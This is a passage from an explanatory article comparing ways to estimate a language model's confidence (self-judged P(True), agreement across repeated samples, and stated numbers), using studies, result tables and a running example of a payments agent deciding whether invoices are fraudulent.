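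Phalod compared P(True) with two scores from the first pass, both renormalized over the options. LL-SUM is the product of the token probabilities, and LL-AVG is that product normalized for length. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | Science, LL-AVG | Science, P(True) | Science, LL-SUM | Misconceptions, LL-AVG | Misconceptions, P(True) | Misconceptions, LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
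| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On the science questions, P(True) was the best of the three signals for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. On the misconception questions, it did worse than LL-SUM for all five models, and TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. The comparison with LL-SUM is imperfect because LL-SUM sometimes selected a different option, and Phalod graded LL-SUM on the options it selected. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since the DeepSeek model is slightly larger than Qwen-7B but did much worse.

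The difference is large when the error limit is strict, as it is for an action threshold. With errors capped at 10%, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the science questions using P(True), 33% using LL-SUM and 1% using LL-AVG. Of the questions about misconceptions, it could answer 12% using LL-SUM but only 0.3% using P(True).

Better ranking did not bring better calibration. Qwen-7B's P(True) had an ECE of 0.24 on science and 0.35 on misconceptions, both worse than LL-AVG. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem in a 4-billion-parameter model whose scores bunched near 0 and 1. Raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions below it only from 25% to 31%, so the two cutoffs led to nearly the same decisions. After further training with log loss, which included examples of the self-check, the share rose from 2% at the 0.1 cutoff to 84% at 0.9. The company would need labelled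 cases to train a model this way.

Phalod cautiously suggests that a model may notice shaky reasoning but not a falsehood it learned in training. An agent reviewing invoices for fraud might catch its own mistake in adding up six of them. But if its training text has taught it that invoices just under a limit usually mean fraud, it will probably apply the same belief when it checks its finding.

### Shared blind spots

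The main objection to P(True) is that the model is judging its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues saw signs of this problem in 2022, when models of every size judged the answers of smaller models more easily. In the test by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not produced.

Some of this comes from how the prompt presents the text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models corrected errors attributed to a user or a tool but missed the same errors in their own output. The average miss rate was 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89%. P(True) should avoid part of this problem if a fresh prompt presents the finding as a proposed answer without saying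 who proposed it.

A model can still favor its own wrong answers when it judges them in a fresh prompt. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote them. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. When the researchers hid the answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. This suggests that much of the problem is missing knowledge or a misread image, which a second look by the same model seldom fixes.

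More capable models also miss errors when they check answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check the steps of difficult math solutions. Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, and Claude labelled nearly everything correct. Using a different model as the judge helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard.

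Jin and colleagues had more success with narrower questions. They identified the smallest visible difference between the model's answer and a rival answer, asked the model what the image showed on that point, and used its report to choose between the two. This method overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and 12% of the right ones. For the six invoices, the equivalent would be to ask whether the delivery notes show one delivery or six, before asking about fraud.

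### The wording of the check

P(True) also depends on the wording of the second prompt. Phalod tried two versions that differed only in their opening sentence, which in one version framed the task as an audit. On the misconceptions, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC was 0.620 with the audit wording, slightly above LL-AVG, and 0.548 with the other, clearly below it. Qwen-7B's AUROC barely changed.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, to write P(True) as a number for 99 trivia answers each. They then reworded the request for the same answers, and one version asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. Each rewording moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a cutoff of 0.8.

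With this method, rephrasings no longer compete for probability, but each can get a different score, which weakens the main argument for the method. Matta and colleagues found this for P(True), along with saturation and incoherent scores for related claims. Kim and Kang found it when models wrote out their confidence in an answer that the researchers supplied. That confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The company therefore also has to fix the wording of the claim in advance.

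### When the model can only write "True"

P(True) is a token probability, so this method works only if the interface returns token probabilities. Even then, the reply may not begin with "True" or "False". *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) notes that some models start with formatting and that reasoning models start with a special thinking token. The paper's method searches backward from the end of the reply for the first "true" or "false" and reads the probabilities there. A short list of returned tokens can also distort the score. Xie and colleagues receive the 20 most likely tokens and assign zero probability to any others, so if "No" is missing from the list, the score is exactly 1, regardless of how the model divided the remaining probability.

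If the interface returns only text, the check gives one of two labels, such as "Y" or "N". About 82% of the answers Gemma marked "Y" were correct, up from 75.5% before the check. A company that needs 95% can't get there by raising the cutoff, because every accepted answer has the same score. Token probabilities are finer-grained. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the gap between the log-probabilities of "Y" and "N" predicted which ones it would later change, with an AUROC of 0.91. The letter alone would have an AUROC of about 0.80, judging by the rates Kumaran and colleagues report.

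One substitute is to ask the model to write P(True) as a number, which makes it a form of stated confidence. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, this number separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.96 for Claude and 0.92 for DeepSeek, though each model made fewer than ten errors. DeepSeek's number averaged 0.78 when 91% of its answers were right, so a 95% threshold would have rejected many correct answers.

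Another substitute is to ask the true/false question many times and count the replies. If the replies are sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, the share of "True" approaches P(True), but slowly. It takes 59 replies of "True" in a row to show with 95% confidence that P(True) is at least 0.95. Repeating the question also doesn't correct for the model's blind spots, which affect every reply.

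## The case for agreement across repeated samples

An agreement score comes from running the same input several times and counting how many of the answers match. Suppose the company gives the agent the supplier's records 20 times, in a fresh session each time. If 17 runs conclude "fraud" and 3 conclude "not fraud", the agreement score is 17/20 = 0.85, and the payment stays below the 95% threshold. In general, for k runs,

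agreement = (runs that gave the most common answer) / k.

The runs differ only because the software draws tokens at random, so the method needs a sampling temperature above zero. This temperature, T, divides the logits just as it does in temperature scaling. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and the runs are nearly identical. Above zero, the choice of T still affects the agreement score. If "yes" leads "no" by a logit difference of 3, a one-word answer will be "yes" in 95.3% of runs at T = 1 but 99.8% at T = 0.5. Published studies have used temperatures from 0.4 to 1, so an agreement of 0.95 in one may not be comparable with 0.95 in another.

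For a one-word answer at T = 1, agreement is just a slow way to estimate the token probability. It becomes a different signal when the agent writes out its working first, because agreement then averages over many lines of reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency as a way to get better answers. Taking the most common of 40 answers instead of a single answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher on questions where more of the runs agreed, so they suggested using agreement to estimate the model's uncertainty.

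### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting matches is easy when the agent must answer "fraud" or "not fraud". When it answers in sentences, counting requires a way to tell which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, count two answers as the same if each implies the other, given the question. They use a small language model to compare pairs of answers, and an answer that matches no existing group starts a new one. When they checked 300 answers by hand, the model was right about 93% of the time on trivia and 96% on reading comprehension.

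They then compute the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

H = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. The entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread out. Suppose ten runs of the payments agent give these answers:

| Answer | Runs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplier split one order to avoid the second signature." | 4 | A |
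| "This is a single order, broken up to stay under the limit." | 3 | A |
| "These are six separate deliveries." | 2 | B |
| "The records don't settle it." | 1 | C |

Treating each wording as a separate answer gives shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.80. The agreement score rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

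This calculation uses the "discrete" version of semantic entropy from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It takes each group's share of the runs as its probability, so it needs only the text of the answers. The original version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group, and the two perform about equally well. Both depend on sensible grouping. In one of the paper's examples, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched, so it wrongly reported uncertainty.

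Entropy is not a probability, so the company can't compare it directly with 95%. With only two possible verdicts, it adds nothing to the agreement score, since an agreement of 0.95 always corresponds to an entropy of 0.20. With more possible answers, entropy can differ between cases that have the same agreement score. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares two cases in which the top answer gets 50% of the runs, an agreement score of 0.50. In the first, one rival gets 49%, and in the second, nine rivals share the other half equally. The entropy is 0.76 in the first case and 1.79 in the second, so the near tie counts as more certain by this measure. The paper also tests subtracting the runner-up's share from the winner's, which gives 0.01 for the near tie and 0.44 for the other case.

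### Why a guess should vary more than knowledge

Agreement is practical because anyone who can send a prompt and read the reply can compute it, without access to the model's internals. It also uses the whole spread of answers, whereas a token probability describes only one.

The deeper argument is that a model with no basis for an answer has to make one up, and what it makes up should vary between random samples. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked which protein a cancer drug targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right variant of the protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. They call such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations. Kuhn and colleagues found the same pattern across many trivia questions. Ten answers to a question contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model got the question wrong, and 1.9 when it got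 it right.

Early comparisons favored agreement over other signals. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, drawing ten answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True). Lyu and colleagues drew 40 answers to each question in nine sets of reasoning problems and compared Brier scores, where lower is better. For Codex, an early OpenAI model, agreement scored 0.151, P(True) 0.179 at best, token probability 0.209 and stated confidence 0.249. For GPT-4, agreement scored 0.119 and a stated percentage 0.181.

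Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models are well calibrated over whole answers when confidence is measured by agreement. They drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. But many post-trained models were overconfident in the same tests, and Lyu and colleagues also found that agreement was generally less well calibrated after models had been trained to follow instructions.

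### A repeated verdict can hide doubt

The argument holds only if variation in a model's output matches uncertainty about the world. An auditor might think a payment is 80% likely to be fraudulent. If she is asked 20 times whether it is fraud, she will answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is always her best answer. Her agreement score will be 100%, although her confidence is 80%.

For her rate of agreement across repeated answers to match her confidence, someone who is 80% sure the answer is "yes" would have to answer "no" at random a fifth of the time. If her 80% is accurate, she would then be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) instead of 80%. Unlike pretraining, training that rewards correct answers therefore favors always giving the best guess, which breaks the link between agreement and confidence. This may be part of the reason why repeated answers from post-trained models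 agree too often.

A misconception learned in training also makes the runs agree on a wrong answer, because it shapes every run. The runs share their evidence too, so if a delivery note is missing from the file, all 20 runs work without it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defined a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, in all of 15 further samples. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low scores are almost true by definition, because the researchers had selected errors that show no variation. The result for P(True) is more informative, because it stayed above chance on the same errors, at 0.53 to 0.75. Larger models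 made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that trend holds, agreement will miss a growing share of errors.

Agreement is weaker evidence on yes/no questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues expected voting to work because faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the *same* answer, but that requires many possible wrong answers, and a fraud verdict has only one. If three runs misread the records in different ways but all conclude "fraud", they count as three agreeing votes. The company could reveal some of these differences by asking each run who did what and counting only the descriptions that match.

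### How many runs a 95% threshold takes

Even if agreement equaled confidence, measuring it accurately near 95% would take many runs. Each payment has a true agreement rate r, the share of runs that would agree if the runs continued forever, and k runs only estimate it. The standard error is √(r(1 − r)/k). For r = 0.9 and k = 20 it is √(0.09/20) ≈ 0.07, so a payment with a true rate of 0.9 will often score 0.95 or more by chance.

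One remedy is to require enough unanimous runs. The probability that all k runs agree is r^k. After k unanimous runs, the 95% lower bound on r is therefore the value at which r^k = 0.05, or 0.05^(1/k). This bound is 0.74 after 10 runs, 0.86 after 20 and 0.94 after 50. It first passes 0.95 at 59 runs, the same number as for repeated "True" replies. If one run gives a different answer, the company needs 93 runs in total. For a 99% threshold, it needs 299 unanimous runs.

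The table compares a loose rule, which escalates when at least 19 of 20 runs return "fraud", with the strict rule, which requires all 59 of 59 runs to return it.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing 19 of 20 | Chance of passing 59 of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7% | about 0% |
| 0.90 | 39% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.97 | 88% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 55% |

The loose rule lets through many payments that should fail, and the strict rule stops most of those that should pass. But the strict rule needs few runs for doubtful payments, because the company can stop at the first disagreement. A payment with a true rate of 0.8 takes five runs on average.

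Lyu and colleagues found that calibration stopped improving after 15 to 20 samples, and that even 3 to 5 helped a lot. This doesn't conflict with the figure of 59. They measured average error over many questions, where the luck of individual samples partly cancels out, while the company has to decide which side of 0.95 one payment is on. (With ten runs, there is no possible score between 0.9 and 1.)

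Agreement across repeated samples measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. After 59 unanimous runs on one payment, the company knows that the model nearly always calls that payment fraud. To learn how often such verdicts are right, it still needs the sample Brom calculated, about 58 cases with known outcomes.

### The 2026 audit

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement as a confidence signal using work submitted by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, producing 265,000 samples on 394 questions. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the rest from AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

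| Model | Mean agreement | Most common answer correct | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement across its samples but was no more accurate than mini. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) highlights the fraction of all errors that an agreement rule accepts, which can be roughly estimated from Ding's figures. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of entries, so it was wrong with high agreement on 37% of all entries (0.77 × 0.48). It was wrong on 52% overall, so an 80% cutoff would have accepted about 70% of its errors.

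*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) points out that the participants did not record exact model versions, which limits how precisely we can interpret the 48%. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found higher agreement for GPT-4.1 (0.89 against 0.82) at equal accuracy. These models are now old, and they do not reason before answering unless told to. But Althoubi's tests give no reason to expect reasoning to remove the problem, because the same model's wrong answers coincided more often when it reasoned first.

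Agreement was somewhat predictive of correctness. The rank correlation between the two was positive for every model and question set, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. In each condition it was higher on AIME than on GPQA, as one would expect if agreement is more informative when there are more possible wrong answers.

Ding also compared three signals on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Stated confidence was the average of ten ratings, and P(True) applied to the model's most common answer.

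| Signal | Questions with a usable value | Rank correlation with correctness (95% interval) | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Agreement had the highest correlation, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the signals. Stated confidence had the lowest, and so best, AURC, though only on the 39 questions where the software could extract a number, which Ding considers a favorable subset. All three signals had calibration errors of 0.30 or more, far too large for a 95% rule.

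On 50 AIME questions, all three signals were weak. The model got few right, so there were few correct answers for any signal to identify. The software could extract a stated confidence for only three of the 50, and the ratings were nearly constant, averaging 0.92. P(True) had a correlation of 0.12.

Some of the agreement on GPQA came from a bias toward certain answer letters. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the intervals overlap. Its most common answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of questions. The company could change the order of the invoices and of the permitted verdicts between runs, so that a verdict that depends on the order shows up as disagreement.

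Many of the errors also persisted when the prompt changed. For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, though a few of those questions may have faulty answer keys. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to examine where such agreement comes from in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they used all runs but one to estimate the model's preferences among the wrong answers, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the result with the remaining run. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong GPQA runs and 59% to 78% on AIME. In five open models they tested themselves, it reproduced essentially all of it. On GPQA, then, the model mostly has a fixed leaning toward a particular wrong answer, and taking more samples only measures that leaning more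 precisely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement provides graded evidence for an answer but does not certify it.

Ding found agreement across samples more useful for saving computation. In a simulation that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed, the average number of samples fell from 50 to about 20 with no increase in errors.

### When different models agree

A company might ask several models in the hope of avoiding one model's consistent biases. In an exploratory check, Ding asked three of Anthropic's Claude models 48 of the GPQA questions, ten times each. Opus 4.7, the largest, gave more consistent answers than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly less accurate (58% against 63%). Among answers with an agreement of at least 0.8, 36% of Opus's were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

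Ding then looked at questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Both companies' models tended to be confident in these shared errors, so a rule requiring high agreement from each model would not have filtered them out. Possible causes of the shared errors include similar training data, common misconceptions and flawed questions.

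Tan and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the open model Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The main difference is that Ding's percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also include questions that the second model got right or answered inconsistently. Their questions also had free-form answers, which leave more room for two models to give different wrong answers.

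A second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first. If the first model labels a payment as fraud in all 20 runs and the second labels it as legitimate, the company has learned something that another 20 runs of the first model would probably not have shown. If the second model also labels it as fraud, the company should not multiply the two error rates, because that would assume the models' errors are independent.

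## The case for a number the model states

Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes in its reply. The payments agent reads the supplier's file and writes "fraud, 97%", and software compares the 97 with the 95% threshold. A stated number is the easiest signal to get. But it is generated text like the rest of the reply, and nothing in the method makes it match how often the model is right.

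### Ways of asking

A company can request the number in several ways, which often give different results.

| Format | Possible reply about the six invoices |
|---|---|
| One number, with the answer | "Fraud, 0.97" |
| One number, in a later turn | "Fraud", then "0.97" in reply to a second question |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | "One order split to avoid a second signature, 0.75; six separate deliveries, 0.20; a clerk's error, 0.05" |
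| A word from a fixed list | "Almost certain" |

The number can range from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Asking for several guesses makes the model consider innocent explanations before it gives a figure. But each figure then covers only one explanation, so if two guesses describe fraud, the company has to add their figures before comparing the total with 95%.

A confidence word such as "likely" has to be converted into a number before it can be compared with a threshold. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, based one conversion on a survey of 123 people about what such words mean to them, and another on how often the model was right when it chose each word.

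*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tests two more formats. In self-probing, the model is asked in a fresh session to write P(True) as a number. In the multi-step format, the model rates each step of its working and software multiplies the ratings, so six steps at 0.97 give 0.83. That product equals the probability of error-free working only if errors in different steps are independent.

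### Why people want a written number

The first argument for a stated number is that it requires little access to the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a written number requires no token probabilities, model weights or repeated runs, so the same request works with both open and closed models.

A model can also state a probability for any proposition. The company can ask for the probability that "at least one of these six invoices is false", or that "an investigator with the bank records would confirm fraud". Token probabilities work best when the answer is one of a few fixed words, and measuring agreement between repeated samples requires answers that software can match. Xiong and colleagues give the example of "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where each word is likely given the words before it but the sentence is false. A stated number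 is supposed to be the probability that the whole sentence is true.

The model can also weigh all the evidence in its context and write out its reasoning. Suppose the company's files show that one in ten runs of invoices just below the limit was fraudulent, and that missing delivery notes are 30 times as common in the fraudulent runs as in the honest ones. If the notes are missing from the current run, the odds of fraud rise from 1:9 to 30:9, a probability of 77%. An agent that writes this out has a reason not to escalate, even though the file looks damning.

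Finally, the manager who must approve an escalation can read "77%" without knowing what a logit is, but she can't check it from the number alone. Sánchez (2026) argues in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that the person who signs needs a "receipt" for each claim, a pointer to a source file that someone else can open and verify. In the example above, the receipts would point to the past cases behind the one in ten and the 30, and the manager would learn more from those cases than from the 77%.

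### The result that made the method popular

Tian and colleagues tested five post-trained models on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. These are the calibration errors (ECE) for the two OpenAI models:

| Model and signal | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, model probability | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, one stated number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
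| GPT-3.5, best of four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, model probability | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, one stated number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated numbers often cut the calibration error by about half or more, which was surprising because post-training had damaged the models' token probabilities and nobody had trained the models specifically to report confidence. But on questions about science and misconceptions, most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. On the science questions, a single stated number was only slightly better than the model probability.

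Tian and colleagues estimated the "model probabilities" from ten sampled answers to each question, grouping answers with the same meaning. They did not read token probabilities from the interface, and several of these models did not provide them. The "model probabilities" are therefore agreement scores, and the stated numbers beat ten-run agreement as much as they beat token probabilities.

The improvement was also mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. For GPT-4 on science questions, the area was 0.820 for the model probability and 0.815 for the best of four guesses. The stated numbers ranked answers clearly better only on questions about misconceptions (0.619 against 0.462).

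GPT-3.5's calibration error on trivia rose from 0.068 to 0.131 when it gave its single confidence number in a later turn instead of with the answer. Asking it to reason step by step first did not help. Confidence stated in words such as "likely" worked about as well as numbers, particularly when each word was converted to a probability based on how often the model had been right when it used that word.

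### Overconfidence and weak ranking

Xiong and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion the same year. They tested five models on eight sets of questions covering arithmetic, dates, law, ethics and common sense. Most stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, a pattern they suggest may imitate how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551, barely better than chance.

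The two papers conflict less than it seems. Tian and colleagues tested short factual questions and said that reasoning tasks remained an open question, while Xiong and colleagues tested mostly reasoning tasks. Tian and colleagues also stressed calibration, while Xiong and colleagues gave equal attention to ranking, where the stated numbers were weakest.

A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on school math problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. The ECE was only 0.064, but with the same confidence on every answer, there was no way to tell the wrong ones from the right ones. For GPT-3.5, agreement across five runs had an average AUROC of 0.730 on five sets of questions, compared with 0.564 for a number stated once after reasoning. None of the five prompt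 formats tested was best everywhere.

### Eighty models in 2025

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The token score was the length-normalized probability of the response.

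| Model | ECE, token score | ECE, stated number | AUROC, token score | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.646 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.091 | 0.177 | 0.707 | 0.721 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.703 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.615 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.688 | 0.689 |

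For most of these models, the stated number was worse calibrated than the token score but ranked answers better. This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 result. It favours the stated number for a company with labelled cases, because recalibration can lower the ECE but can't improve the ranking. However, the token score was a weak baseline, because it was averaged over a whole explanation, which gives little weight to the few tokens that contain the answer.

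Where Tao and colleagues tested agreement between repeated samples, it did better than both token probabilities and stated numbers. For Qwen3 (32B), the share of ten further runs that matched the original answer had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817.

Tao and colleagues themselves favor a signal based on hedging. The prompt told the models to hedge if they were unsure, and a second model read each response with its number removed and scored how certain it sounded. Averaged over all 80 models, this score beat the other two single-run signals by roughly 10% on both measures. Part of that lead may be an artifact, because small models often ignored the instructions and gave responses that were scored as uncertain, many of which were also wrong. For GPT-4.1, the hedging score and the stated number had the same AUROC, 0.748.

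### One model, three templates

If a stated number measures something stable, asking for it differently should give similar results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. The models answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three on facts and three on math, and gave their confidence in three formats:

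- a whole number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The number and the label correlated at 0.13, the label and the choice at 0.25, and the number and the choice at −0.07.

Saturation explains some of this, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, and a signal that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. But saturation doesn't explain the contradictions. Under the third format's scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the probability of being right is above 2/3, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. The models passed in 27% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more.

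Ghosh and colleagues also found that a low ECE can make an uninformative signal look good. To show this, they split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when a signal separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency.

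The ten payments from the earlier example fall into groups of four, four and two, with fraud rates of 75%, 50% and 0%. Five of the ten are frauds, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Reliability is 0.4 × 0.22² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.021, and resolution is 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.50² = 0.075. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.021 − 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.196, the same Brier score as before. The constant signal of 0.50 from the same example has a resolution of 0.

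On 842 questions for which all the signals were available, the models were right 28% of the time, and the results were:

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label, as a number | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement of ten runs | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated label had half the calibration error of agreement between repeated samples, but only because its values stayed close to the 28% average. Agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score. These figures are for the five labels after recalibration. The raw percentages would probably have been far worse, since most were 90 or above.

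The audit covers one family of small, older models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Some larger models use a wider range of numbers, but others also state mostly high ones.

### What the strongest models do

ConfidenceBench provides the best recent evidence for stated numbers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions covered physical scenes, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone present could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access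 (0.105). Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875.

Claude's numbers were spread over the whole range, and its answers were more often right when it stated a higher number. But five of the 15 models scored worse than the guessing baseline, including one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. On the unknowable questions, the strongest models tended to state 25% even though they guessed right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this underconfidence safer than overconfidence for most uses.

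Sánchez's test is closer to the payments example. Agents searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence in that range, with an average of 94.5, and 95% of them were right. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy in this range fell to 89%, while its average confidence hardly changed (93.5). So a 95% rule would have accepted most of GPT-5.6-sol's answers, right or wrong, and calibration measured with only relevant documents would have overstated Fable 5's reliability when irrelevant ones were present.

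These figures may overstate the gaps, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers in unlisted formats as wrong. Sánchez found that confident wrong answers remained common under every scoring method.

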